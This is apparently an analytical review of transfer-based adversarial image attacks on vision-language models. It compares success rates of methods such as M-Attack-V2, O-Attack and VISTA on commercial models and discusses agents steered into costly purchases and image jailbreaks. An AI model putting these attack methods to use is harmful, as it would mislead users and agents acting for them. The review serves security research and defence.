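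Changing the target region causes a separate problem, because it can pull the picture towards a different meaning at each step. If the target shows a dog on a beach, one region may contain the dog and the next only sand. M-Attack-V2 crops the target only slightly and adds a few pictures with similar content as targets. It also averages the gradients of several regions before each step. Together these changes raise the similarity between successive steps to about 0.2.

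### What averaging can and cannot remove

Zhao, Li and colleagues state a bound for the averaging. Let $g_k$ be the gradient from the $k$-th region, $\mu$ the mean gradient over all possible regions, and $\sigma^2$ the average squared length of the deviation $g_k - \mu$. Let $\bar\rho$ be the average correlation between the deviations of two regions. For the average of $K$ gradients, they give

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\right) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

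The formula comes from expanding the square of a sum of $K$ deviations. The $K$ squared deviations each contribute $\sigma^2$, and the $K(K-1)$ products of two different deviations each contribute about $\bar\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $K^2$ gives the two parts of the formula.

Suppose $\sigma^2 = 100$ and $\bar\rho = 0.1$. A single region has a variance of 100. With five regions the bound is $20 + 8 = 28$, and with twenty it is $5 + 9.5 = 14.5$. The bound never falls below 10, however many regions the attack averages, because its second term approaches $\bar\rho\sigma^2 = 10$. Most of the benefit comes from the first few regions, but each additional region requires more computation.

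As stated, the bound isn't quite right. The proof multiplies the average correlation by the average size of the deviations, which works only if correlation and size are unrelated. For example, two regions might have deviations that half of the time both have length 10 and point the same way, and otherwise both have length 1 and point opposite ways. The average correlation is 0 and $\sigma^2$ is 50.5, so the bound gives 25.25 for the variance of the average deviation. But that average has length 10 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so its true variance is 50. The formula holds exactly if $\bar\rho$ is instead defined as the average inner product of two deviations divided by $\sigma^2$.

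The paper's interpretation of the second part is also doubtful. It describes this part as the direction that different regions share, which averaging preserves. But the shared direction is $\mu$, which the variance excludes. The second part contains only error that several regions happen to have in common.

The bound applies only to the surrogate's gradients. It explains why the attack takes steadier steps, but doesn't show whether the finished picture works on another encoder. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested transfer to commercial models and found that removing the averaging lowered success.

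### Which surrogates resemble which victims

Using 1,000 pictures, the same paper measures how close pictures computed on one encoder come to their targets under nine others. The score is presumably a cosine similarity. Unrelated pictures score differently on each encoder, so only results for the same victim encoder are comparable.

Against the large version of DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions, attacks computed on the two smaller DINOv2 encoders scored 0.38 and 0.51. Attacks computed on the six CLIP encoders scored between 0.09 and 0.21. How the encoders were trained therefore seems to matter a great deal.

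The size of the squares matters less consistently. Attacks on one CLIP encoder with 32-pixel squares scored 0.58 when the surrogate had the same square size and at most 0.39 with any other surrogate. Attacks on a CLIP encoder with 16-pixel squares scored 0.57 with a surrogate of the same square size, and 0.53 and 0.55 with two surrogates that had 32-pixel squares. Zhao, Li and colleagues conclude that transfer between different square sizes is the hardest case. Their results support this for the attacked encoders with 32-pixel squares but not for the one with 16-pixel squares.

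In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied untargeted transfer to complete vision-language models. They point out that a transferred attack must disturb the victim's encoder, and that the disturbance must then survive the projector and alter what the language model writes. An attack can disturb the encoder but fail to alter the output if it affects only parts of the picture that the answer doesn't depend on.

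Their most useful experiment keeps the victim fixed and changes the surrogate. The victim was LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder is a CLIP ViT-L/14, and the limit was 8 steps. An attack counted as successful if another model judged that the new caption could not reasonably describe the original picture. The last column gives the CLIP score for how well the new caption fits the original picture. Captions of unaltered pictures score 0.315.

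| Surrogate | Success | Fit of the caption |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 55% | 0.297 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 37% | 0.310 |
| SigLIP | 34% | 0.312 |
| DINOv2-B | 20% | 0.316 |

SigLIP, a Google encoder that also learned from captioned pictures, did almost as well as the smaller CLIP. This fits the idea that similar training produces shared features.

The 20% success rate for DINOv2 is probably not due to transfer, because the captions fit the pictures as well as they did before the attack. Another weak attack in the study also left the fit at 0.315, yet had a success rate of 18%. The judge apparently rejects nearly a fifth of LLaVA's captions even without an attack. If so, the attack itself added only about 35 percentage points with the matching type of encoder and about 15 with the other two caption-trained encoders.

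Even in the first row, the encoder may not be fully known. The name CLIP ViT-L/14 covers a 224-pixel and a 336-pixel version with different weights, and LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version. If the attack used the other one, the mismatch could help explain why the damage was so much milder than in VEAttack's tests on the same model.

### Untargeted attacks on six open models

Zhang, Bai and colleagues also kept CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate and varied the victim model. The classification test used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and the questions were about text in pictures. The last two columns give error rates before and after the attack.

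| Victim | Encoder | Captions judged wrong | Classification errors | Errors on text questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.8% | 54% → 99.6% | 90% → 98% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 55% | 7% → 65% | 51% → 64% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 41% | 17% → 67% | 42% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Its own | 39% | 10% → 51% | 19% → 58% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 39% | 28% → 84% | 89% → 94% |
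| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 33% | 13% → 55% | 8% → 56% |

The classification column is the best evidence here that untargeted attacks work on unknown encoders, because it also gives each model's error rate without an attack. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, went from one error in ten to one in two under attack. However, CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and a model may be easier to confuse when it has so little detail.

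The results on the text questions are harder to interpret. OpenFlamingo and BLIP-2 got about nine in ten wrong even before any attack. On Kimi-VL, all eight attacks in the study produced between 51% and 56% errors, including some that barely affected captions. It may be that any added pattern makes models misread text in pictures. A test with random noise would settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

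Zhang, Bai and colleagues have a caption written for the picture, find the patches it describes, and concentrate the change there. They report a limit of 8 steps, but their formula fixes only the average over the picture, so their attack can change pixels in those patches by more than the methods they compare it with can. When they spread the allowance evenly, the success rate fell from 55% to 49% on LLaVA and from 39% to 31% on Qwen2.5-VL. VT-Attack, the best earlier encoder-only attack, reached 46% and 31%, so much of the advantage came from the uneven allowance.

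To justify concentrating on those patches, they compared which parts of a picture different models attend to. For each pair of models, they took the fifth of the patches that each model attended to most, and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. The result for LLaVA and the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder was 0.11, which is no better than chance, because two random fifths of a picture would share 4% of the patches and cover 36% between them. CLIP ViT-B/16 also scored 0.11 with LLaVA, although it was a much worse surrogate, so overlap in attention is a poor guide to which surrogate will work. The patches that the caption describes agreed better with LLaVA's attention, at 0.22.

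InternVL3 still produced an acceptable caption more than half of the time under this untargeted attack, yet M-Attack put at least one target word into 95% of the descriptions by InternVL3's successor. This is surprising because untargeted attacks are normally easier. M-Attack had twice the pixel limit, several surrogates and a looser criterion, which may explain the whole difference. Using a target picture may also help the attack transfer. Pushing a representation away from its starting point can exploit any peculiarity of the surrogate, whereas a real target picture moves it towards content that other encoders also recognise. Comparing the two kinds of attack with the same surrogates and pixel limit could tell these explanations apart.

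### A probe with four encoders

Qian and Kang measured transfer by an agent's actions rather than a model's text. The agent receives a screenshot of a shop with one cheap and one expensive item, and is instructed to buy the cheapest. The attack alters the photograph of the expensive item by at most 8 steps and succeeds if the agent selects that item. In a supplementary test, they tried the attack on four encoders.

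| Victim's encoder | Success |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 82% |
| EVA-CLIP-8B | 52% |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 45% |
| InternViT-6B | 39% |

We would expect this order if related encoders share more features, because EVA-CLIP is the most closely related to CLIP of the other three encoders. Qian and Kang call the test preliminary and warn against treating the rates as definitive. They don't report how many scenarios they used. Even with all 200 from their main experiment, the sampling error would be about seven percentage points either way, so the order of encoders next to each other in the ranking could be due to chance.

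The attack also uses gradients from the answers of two complete models, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6, so it is not encoder-only either. The 82% matches the paper's main result, in which the attacker had full access to the victim, so the drop to 52% may reflect the loss of that access as well as the change of encoder.

A bigger problem is that each scenario has only two items. If an agent could no longer match prices to products and guessed, it would pick the expensive one about half the time. The success rates of 39% to 52% with the other three encoders are consistent with such guessing, so the attack may have confused those agents without steering them. Scenarios with ten items would distinguish confusion from steering, because a confused agent would rarely pick the target by chance.

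## Tests on commercial models and on agents

Researchers test a commercial model by altering pictures using surrogate encoders, sending them to the model through the company's API, and reading the replies. Most tests let each pixel change by up to 16 steps out of 255. When people looked for changes of that size, they missed more than half of the altered pictures.

### M-Attack-V2 on six commercial models

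In the October 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 and competing attacks on models from four companies. They took 100 pairs of photographs and altered the first in each pair to resemble the second, using four CLIP encoders as surrogates. An attack succeeded if a judge model rated the tested model's description of the altered photograph as similar enough to its description of the second. The table gives success rates in percent.

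| Method | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 0–2 | 1–3 | 2–4 | 1–2 | 1–5 | 1–2 |
| SGHA-Attack | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| AnyAttack | 28 | 19 | 22 | 31 | 49 | 34 |
| M-Attack | 40 | 40 | 24 | 85 | 95 | 88 |
| FOA-Attack | 44 | 45 | 22 | 87 | 97 | 92 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60 | 61 | 76 | 97 | 98 | 95 |
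| MPCAttack, extra surrogates | 48 | 38 | 49 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| M-Attack-V2, extra surrogates | 73 | 75 | 83 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

AttackVLM is the picture-matching method from 2023, and its ranges cover three surrogates. SGHA-Attack and MPCAttack date from 2026. The last two rows add surrogates that are not CLIP encoders, namely DINOv2 and the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B.

M-Attack-V2 nearly always works on the Claude, Grok and Gemini models. It works less often on the three GPT-6 models, but still more than half the time. The paper has no control with unaltered pictures, but AttackVLM's scores serve almost as well, because its changes to the pictures have the same maximum size and almost never count as successes. Coincidence therefore explains very few of the successes in the other rows.

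With 100 pairs, chance can move a rate of 60% by about ten percentage points either way. Other tables in the paper, apparently at the same settings, give 68% and 69% for Astra, and 58% and 72% for Luna instead of 76%. The models' output is also partly random, so the same picture can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

A larger test with 1,000 pairs gives steadier success rates. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 53% of pairs with Astra, compared with 28% for the original M-Attack. The rates were 52% and 26% with Sol, 61% and 32% with Luna, 88% and 72% with Gemini, and 97% and 87% with Grok. The test did not include Claude Sonnet 5.5.

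Success depends strongly on how much the attacker may change each pixel. These are the rates for M-Attack-V2 on 100 pairs, in percent:

| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 44 | 68 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 51 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 49 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 69 | 94 |
| Grok 4.7 | 57 | 98 | 100 |

At 4 steps, M-Attack-V2 did better than every other method in the comparison, and none of the others exceeded 8% on a GPT-6 model. But a defender can't limit an attacker to 4 steps. The limit matters only where a person might look at the picture and notice something wrong.

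### What the judge accepts

The judge model compares the victim's descriptions of two pictures, the altered picture and the untouched target. It scores their similarity from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the score reaches a threshold. The comparison uses the victim's own description of the target instead of a caption written by a person, so that the victim's ordinary mistakes don't count against the attack.

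Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3, as the M-Attack paper did. If the target shows a man asleep in bed with two cats, a reply about a cat on a sofa might pass at 0.3 but would probably fail at 0.8.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, measured how much the threshold matters. Their attack, VISTA, covers parts of a picture one at a time, records how a model's description changes, and concentrates the perturbation on the parts that change it most. Like the other methods, it then computes the perturbation on surrogate models. The version in this table also needs query access, because it sent the victim model 121 queries per picture to find those parts.

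| Victim | Threshold 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

The pictures and replies are the same in every column. At 0.3, GPT-5 looks more vulnerable than Gemini, but at 0.8 the two look equally vulnerable. Claude's rate falls to a tenth of its original value.

Human judgement supports the lower threshold, about 0.3. Three people read 300 replies without knowing the judge model's verdicts and decided whether each reply matched the target. By majority vote, they accepted 77.7% of the replies, and the judge accepted 79.3% at a threshold of 0.3. The majority vote and the judge agreed on 93.7% of individual replies. A threshold of 0.8 rejects many replies that people would accept.

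But people can accept a reply that gets only the main subject right. Keyword matching, the criterion in the InternVL3.5 tests, shows how often replies are only partly right. In the VISTA tests, 91% of GPT-5's replies contained at least one of three keywords, 39% at least two, and 22% all three. For M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra, 69% of replies contained at least a quarter of the keywords, 50% at least half, and 20% all of them. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 99%, 88% and 48%.

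The loosest of these keyword criteria is also the easiest to meet by chance. On Astra, 12% to 14% of replies to AttackVLM's pictures contained at least a quarter of the keywords, whether the limit was 4, 8 or 16 steps. A real effect would probably have grown with the limit, so roughly one reply in eight seems to match by luck. Fewer replies pass the judge's threshold of 0.3 by chance, since AttackVLM passed it at most 2% of the time on the same model.

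Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge in their tests, and it was also one of the models attacked. That could bias the scores, although the attacks succeeded at almost the same rate on Sol as on GPT-6 Astra. For the 1,000-pair test, Astra wrote the keywords for the 900 targets that had no human-written ones. On the other 100, Astra's keywords led to the same verdict as the human-written ones in 87% to 93% of cases, depending on how many keywords had to match.

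The right criterion depends on what the attacker needs. If the attacker wants a model to report an ambulance where there is a tank, getting the main object right is enough. An attacker who needs a particular number, name or sentence in the reply can expect success rates well below those at 0.3.

### Two further studies and their disagreements

The largest recent test, by Nie, Zhang and colleagues, covers ten commercial models and 1,000 pairs of pictures. Their paper, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026), introduced O-Attack, which matches features from several late layers of the surrogates instead of only the last. They counted an attack as successful when the similarity score exceeded 0.5. The table gives success rates in percent.

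| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 46.5 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8 | 76.4 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2 | 66.7 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6 | 79.6 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9 | 77.9 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5 | 67.8 | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9 | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Step 3.7 | 17.0 | 46.3 | 70.6 |
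| Average | 36.2 | 65.5 | 77.1 |

These rates are more impressive than they look beside those of Zhao and colleagues, because the threshold was stricter. In the VISTA data, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered success rates by 26 to 39 percentage points. O-Attack also did better than its rivals with smaller changes. At 8 steps, it succeeded in 47.7% of attempts, averaged over the first six models in the table, compared with 34.3% for the best rival.

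Nie and colleagues list some of the commercial models they attacked, namely Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5, as having public weights. An attacker could download the exact encoder of any of these, which would probably raise the success rate further. The source they cite for Gemini 3.1 describes Flash-Lite, a small version of the model. They did not test O-Attack on any GPT-6 model.

In October, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested VISTA on three models with 100 pairs and the looser threshold of 0.3. Without querying the victim, VISTA succeeded on 93% of pairs with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. M-Attack did about as well on the first two, at 96% and 81%, but reached only 9% on Claude. Querying the victim raised VISTA's rates by four to six percentage points, which is within the sampling error.

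The 9% is hard to reconcile with the results of Nie and colleagues, who report 42.8% for M-Attack on "Claude 4.6". They also cite Sonnet 4.6, and their stricter threshold should make their figure lower. FOA-Attack shows a similar gap, with 20% in one study and 50% in the other. The two groups used different pairs of pictures and may have used different model settings, or Anthropic may have changed the model between the tests. Neither paper discusses the difference. VISTA's large advantage over M-Attack on Claude therefore depends on a baseline that Nie and colleagues found to be almost five times as high.

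AnyAttack's scores vary even more. It reached 19% to 49% in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, 5% to 31% in those by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, and an average of 2.1% in those by Nie and colleagues. The studies used different victim models and thresholds, but such a large gap suggests that the groups also ran the attack differently.

Zhao and colleagues describe two ways a rival attack's score can come out too low. The published code of SSA-CWA, an attack from 2023, reads its pictures in alphabetical order, so a tester who assumes another order would compare each result with the wrong target. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this. They could not correct for a problem with SGHA-Attack, which uses generated pictures that its developers never released. The official code substitutes the target picture when these are missing, so SGHA-Attack's 1% to 4% is a score for the public code, and the complete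 method might do better.

Every one of these papers also ranks its own method first. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does the same, comparing its method with seven rivals, including M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, on six commercial and six open models. Researchers naturally take more care over their own method than over someone else's, so a low score for a rival is weak evidence that a model resists that attack. A high score for any method is still good evidence that the model is vulnerable.

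### Success rates across model generations

The original M-Attack became known for success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. It still worked on GPT-5, where Zhao and colleagues measured 98%, but its rate on GPT-6 Astra was 40%, or 28% in the larger test. Results for M-Attack-V2 show that newer models are not always harder to attack:

| Company | Earlier model | Success | Newer model | Success |
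|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 100% | GPT-6 Astra | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 | 67% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% |

GPT-4o judged the replies of the earlier models and GPT-6.1 Sol judged those of the newer ones, and the two may not be equally strict. If GPT-6.1 Sol is stricter, that could explain part of the drop in attack success on OpenAI's models, but the true rise on Anthropic's would be even larger than measured. Keyword matching shows the same trends, with the share of replies containing at least a quarter of the keywords falling from 92% to 69% between the two OpenAI models and rising from 56% to 99% between the two Anthropic models.

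Nobody outside these companies knows what they changed. A new encoder, a higher picture resolution or training against such attacks could each alter the success rate, and an attack that happens to resemble the new encoder more closely would succeed more often. Zhao and colleagues warn that providers update their models and that absolute rates may shift. A company that tests one version can't assume the result holds for the next.

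Better attacks have also partly reversed the drop in success rates. On GPT-5.4, M-Attack succeeded on 29% of pairs and O-Attack on 77%, with the same kinds of surrogate, limit on pixel changes and threshold. A low success rate for last year's attack is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist newer ones.

### Models that reason before they answer

M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of pairs with OpenAI's o3, which can write out intermediate steps before it replies and zoom in on parts of a picture. Both abilities might be expected to help it detect an altered picture. In Zhao and colleagues' examples, o3 sometimes answered directly and sometimes reasoned briefly. In one case it flagged the centre of the picture as uncertain and zoomed in to inspect it, but its final answer still resembled the target.

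Zooming in can break a match computed for the whole picture, but M-Attack-V2 matches random regions, which may be why its changes survived. The example also shows that a model can detect an oddity without treating the picture as suspect. The model was asked for a description and had no instruction to report suspected tampering.

Reasoning also gave little protection in other tests. VISTA succeeded on 81% of pairs with o3. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded on 60% in extended-thinking mode and 64% in normal mode. On GPT-5, M-Attack-V2 reached 100% at low reasoning effort, 96% at medium and 99% at high.

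Nie and colleagues go further and argue that reasoning can amplify the attack. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high reasoning effort. If they used 100 pictures, this difference could easily be chance, and the test would need repeating on a larger set. The weaker claim, that more reasoning is not a dependable defence, has much better support.

### From a false description to an action

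Nearly all of these tests prompt the victim model for a description. The wording of the request hardly matters, since using four different versions changed VISTA's success rates by at most three percentage points. Systems that act on a model's output often prompt it with narrower questions, and there is less evidence on those.

Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models specific questions about the original content of 300 photographs from a standard question-answering test. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% on untouched pictures to 16.1% under O-Attack and 29.3% under M-Attack. This measures only disruption, so it doesn't show that an attacker can choose the answer to a narrow question.

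The kind of picture seems to matter less. Zhao and colleagues used M-Attack-V2 to alter satellite images and chest X-rays, and the attack succeeded on 73% to 97% of them against three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. The targets were the same everyday photographs as before, so success meant that a model described an X-ray as, for example, a street scene. A doctor would notice that at once, so real harm in a hospital would require a plausible but false finding. The experiment did not measure how often an attacker could produce one.

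Some systems act directly on the model's judgment of a picture, so an attacker who changes that judgment needs no further step. Content moderation is the clearest example. Nie and colleagues report that O-Attack led two recent models to classify most unsafe pictures as safe.

When an agent shops, books or sends messages, there are more steps between the picture and the harm. In Qian and Kang's shopping-agent study, an altered product photograph led the agent to pick the more expensive of two items about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

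Qian and Kang got that result by using gradients from complete models to optimise directly for the agent's choice, so the product did not have to look like anything else to the agent. An encoder-only attacker lacks those gradients and would have to find a target photograph that, when shown unaltered, leads the agent to buy the product. The study shows that an altered product photograph can steer a purchase, but not that an attacker can do this without access to a complete model.

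The damage from a false description also depends on the agent's permissions. Suppose a picture misleads the model in 53% of attempts and, to use two invented figures, the agent then proposes the attacker's action in half of those cases and the user approves one proposal in five. The attack then does harm in about 5% of attempts, or about 27% if the agent acts without asking. The earlier audio experiments offer some support for this, since a model that often asked for confirmation before sending an email was harder to exploit.

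Memory could make the damage last longer. An assistant that saves notes about pictures it has seen may store the false description and use it weeks later, when the user no longer has the picture in view. The attacker then doesn't need the model to act immediately, but the assistant must save the wrong detail, retrieve it when it is relevant and rely on it. Success rates for descriptions don't measure any of these steps.

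### Evidence from outside research

There seems to be no public record of anyone using this kind of altered picture or sound against a deployed product outside a research test. The studies above are motivated by the harm an attacker could do and cite no incidents.

Computing time is unlikely to be the reason. On a single high-end gaming card, Zhao and colleagues needed about 24 seconds per picture for a reduced version of M-Attack-V2, and Nie and colleagues needed just under five minutes for the full version. Attackers may have easier options. Someone who controls a web page or a product listing can write misleading text there without any computation, and can state exactly what the agent should do.

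Such attacks would also be hard to recognise. The victim sees only a wrong answer, and models also misdescribe pictures when there is no attack. To tell an attack from an ordinary error, an investigator would need the exact file the model received, and preferably the original picture. A company that discards uploaded pictures, or keeps only reduced copies, might never detect an attack. The lack of recorded cases is therefore some evidence that these attacks are not yet common, but not proof that they have never happened.

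## Why some attacks transfer between models and others do not

Researchers using only surrogate encoders can often change how a commercial model interprets an image. Two studies from 2024 seem to contradict this. Both tried to make jailbreak images, which get a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In both, an image that worked on one open model almost never worked on another.

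### The failed transfers

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models. They looked for universal images, each meant to work with many harmful requests. The images had little or no effect on models they weren't computed on, even when the researchers used eight different models at once to compute them. By contrast, attacks that change what a model recognizes in an image usually transfer better when computed on several models.

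Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between models with the same starting weights and slightly different training data, and between saved stages of a single model's training. Transfer to a victim model improved when they computed the attack image on a larger group of models that closely resembled it.

Even small differences in training could prevent transfer. Some developers first train the projector alone and then train it together with the language model, while others skip the first stage. Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer between models that differed in this way, although they had started from the same weights. They concluded that how the encoder's output enters the language model plays a critical role in transfer.

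*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar et al., 2024) reports the same problem in Meta's Chameleon models. These models convert images into tokens and process them in the same network as text, with no projector between an encoder and a pretrained language model. Chameleon was the only open model family with this design at the time, so the result may not hold for other models of this kind.

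### Changing the input or changing the representation

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, October 2025) distinguishes attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its hidden representation, and argues that only the first kind normally transfers.

Their argument starts from a simplified network, $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. Here $\phi(x)$ is the hidden representation, a vector with $H$ entries, and the weights $w$ turn it into a single output number. A second network uses an invertible matrix $Q$ to store the same information in different coordinates:

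$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w.$$

The two changes cancel out:

$$\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w \cdot Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

The networks therefore give the same output for every input, including every altered input, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly.

If the attacker adds the same vector $\delta$ directly to both hidden representations, the first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $\tilde w \cdot \delta = w \cdot Q\delta$. Gupta and colleagues state that the two effects are equal if and only if $w^{\top}Q = w^{\top}$, but this condition is necessary only if the effects must be equal for every $\delta$. A single attack has the same effect on both networks if $w \cdot Q\delta = w \cdot \delta$, which is much easier to satisfy.

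For example, let $w = (1, 0)$ and let $Q$ be a quarter turn that gives $\tilde w = (0, -1)$. The stated condition fails, but $\delta = (1, -1)$ still raises both outputs by 1. With $\delta = (1, 0)$, the first output rises by 1 and the second doesn't change.

An attacker who wants the largest effect from a vector of fixed length will point it in the direction of $w$. If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection, the effect on the second network, divided by the effect on the first, is

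$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to a right angle to any given one. The average size of $R$, ignoring its sign, is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$.

For $H = 4096$, as in the vectors that LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model reads, the average size of $R$ is about 0.012, so the second network typically feels little more than 1% of the effect. Half of the time, that effect is in the wrong direction. The probability that the size of $R$ reaches 0.1 is at most

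$$2e^{-(H-1)\times 0.1^2/2} = 2e^{-20.475},$$

which is less than 3 in a billion.

The paper also says that the size of the harm falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, but by its own formula, quadrupling the number of dimensions only halves the average size of $R$. The probability of a large $R$ does fall exponentially.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. A larger difficulty is that an image jailbreak changes pixels, which are part of the input, so the theorem alone would predict perfect transfer between the two networks. To explain the failures, they also assume that text is the language model's real input and that a picture is more like a disturbance of its internal state. The mathematics doesn't establish this assumption, so the case for it depends on experiments.

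### Experiments on three kinds of model

Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of one small image classifier on CIFAR-10, varying only the random numbers used in training. They attacked the copies with a single change meant to move 20 pictures from one category to another chosen category. A change to the pixels worked almost as well on other copies as on those used to compute it, but a change to a hidden layer seldom worked on other copies, with occasional exceptions at the first layer tested.

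Computing the hidden-layer change on up to seven copies at once didn't help it transfer. This fits the theory, because independently trained networks may have no common direction in their hidden coordinates for an attack to use. Using several surrogates can help pixel changes transfer because the surrogates all receive the same pixels.

The pixel changes in the classifier experiment may have been very large. The smallest limit was 0.25, which is 64 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. That would be four times the usual limit in tests on commercial models, and large enough to draw features of another category over a small picture. The experiment shows a clear difference between the two kinds of attack, but it is weaker evidence about changes that people might overlook.

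For language models, the attack placed learned vectors, which did not have to correspond to any words, in front of the user's text. Gupta and colleagues tested eight models in three groups. The models in each group used vectors of the same length. Vectors learned on one model had almost no effect on the others in its group. Their effect on the attacked model also varied widely between runs, which the researchers list as a limit on their conclusions.

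The vision-language experiment used 16 models, each with an encoder, a projector and a language model. A text attack computed on two of them could work every time on one other model and fail completely on another. Attacks seemed to transfer better between models that shared a language model, while sharing an encoder made little difference.

The models received only text in that experiment, so the contrast with images comes from comparing these attacks with the earlier image attacks. Text and images differ in many ways besides where they enter the model. This comparison is weaker evidence than the classifier experiment, which compared both kinds of attack on the same networks.

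### When transfer returned

The best support for the explanation comes from closely related models. Gupta and colleagues further trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave 13 versions including the original. Learned vectors that worked on one version consistently worked on others, often equally well.

The hidden vectors that two versions of a model produced for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. The pattern also matches the two settings in which Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer, since both involved closely related models.

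A second similarity measure, CKA, compares how two models arrange a set of inputs relative to one another, so rotating all of one model's vectors does not change the score. CKA was above 0.99 for the related versions, but it also reached 0.99 for some unrelated models. Two networks that store the same information in rotated coordinates would have this combination of high CKA and low cosine similarity.

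That is only suggestive, because the paper's formula does not subtract the average vector first. If all inputs share a large common component, the score can approach 1 even when the models arrange the inputs differently.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for where image jailbreaks stop transferring. They compared the vectors that pairs of vision-language models produced for the same pictures. Just after the projector, the vectors were not similar for any pair, but in the language model's last layer they were very similar for models built on the same language model. When the researchers altered the projected vectors, bypassing the encoder and projector, the attacks transferred. They concluded that the projector prevents image jailbreaks from transferring.

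According to the paper's abstract, such attacks transfer when the vectors after the projector are sufficiently aligned, which conflicts with the paper's finding that no pair of models was similar at that point. The simplified network suggests a way to resolve this conflict. A fixed vector transfers if both models respond to it in the same way, even if a given picture produces different vectors in each. Two versions of the same language model could respond alike to a given vector while their projectors map the same picture to different vectors.

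### Why attacks on perception may be different

An encoder-only attack changes pixels and takes its target from a real picture or sound. Suppose that the victim's encoder $E_V$ stores the same information as the surrogate $E_S$ in different coordinates, so that $E_V(x) = Q^{-1}E_S(x)$. Then

$$E_S(x') = E_S(t) \quad \text{implies} \quad E_V(x') = E_V(t).$$

If the surrogate represents both the altered picture and the target as $(3, 4)$, a victim whose coordinates are rotated 90 degrees from the surrogate's represents both as $(-4, 3)$. The two still match, and the victim's language model has learned to interpret vectors in these coordinates. Vectors that are only close to each other stay equally close, because a rotation doesn't change distances.

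In an image jailbreak, the attacker searches for any vector that makes one particular language model misbehave, rather than aiming for a fixed target vector. Suppose the surrogate's language model misbehaves at $(5, 0)$, and the victim's encoder produces the same vectors as the surrogate's but rotated by 90 degrees. The same altered picture would then produce $(0, 5)$ in the victim, whose own projector and language model may not misbehave there. Training makes different models respond similarly to ordinary pictures, but it does much less to make them respond similarly to vectors that ordinary pictures never produce.

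This explanation would reconcile the failed jailbreaks with the successful attacks on commercial models, but it is an inference that no study discussed here has tested directly. It also assumes that the two encoders remain related by $Q$ on altered pictures. That cannot always be true, because a match on one encoder would then always carry over to the other, and many transfers fail.

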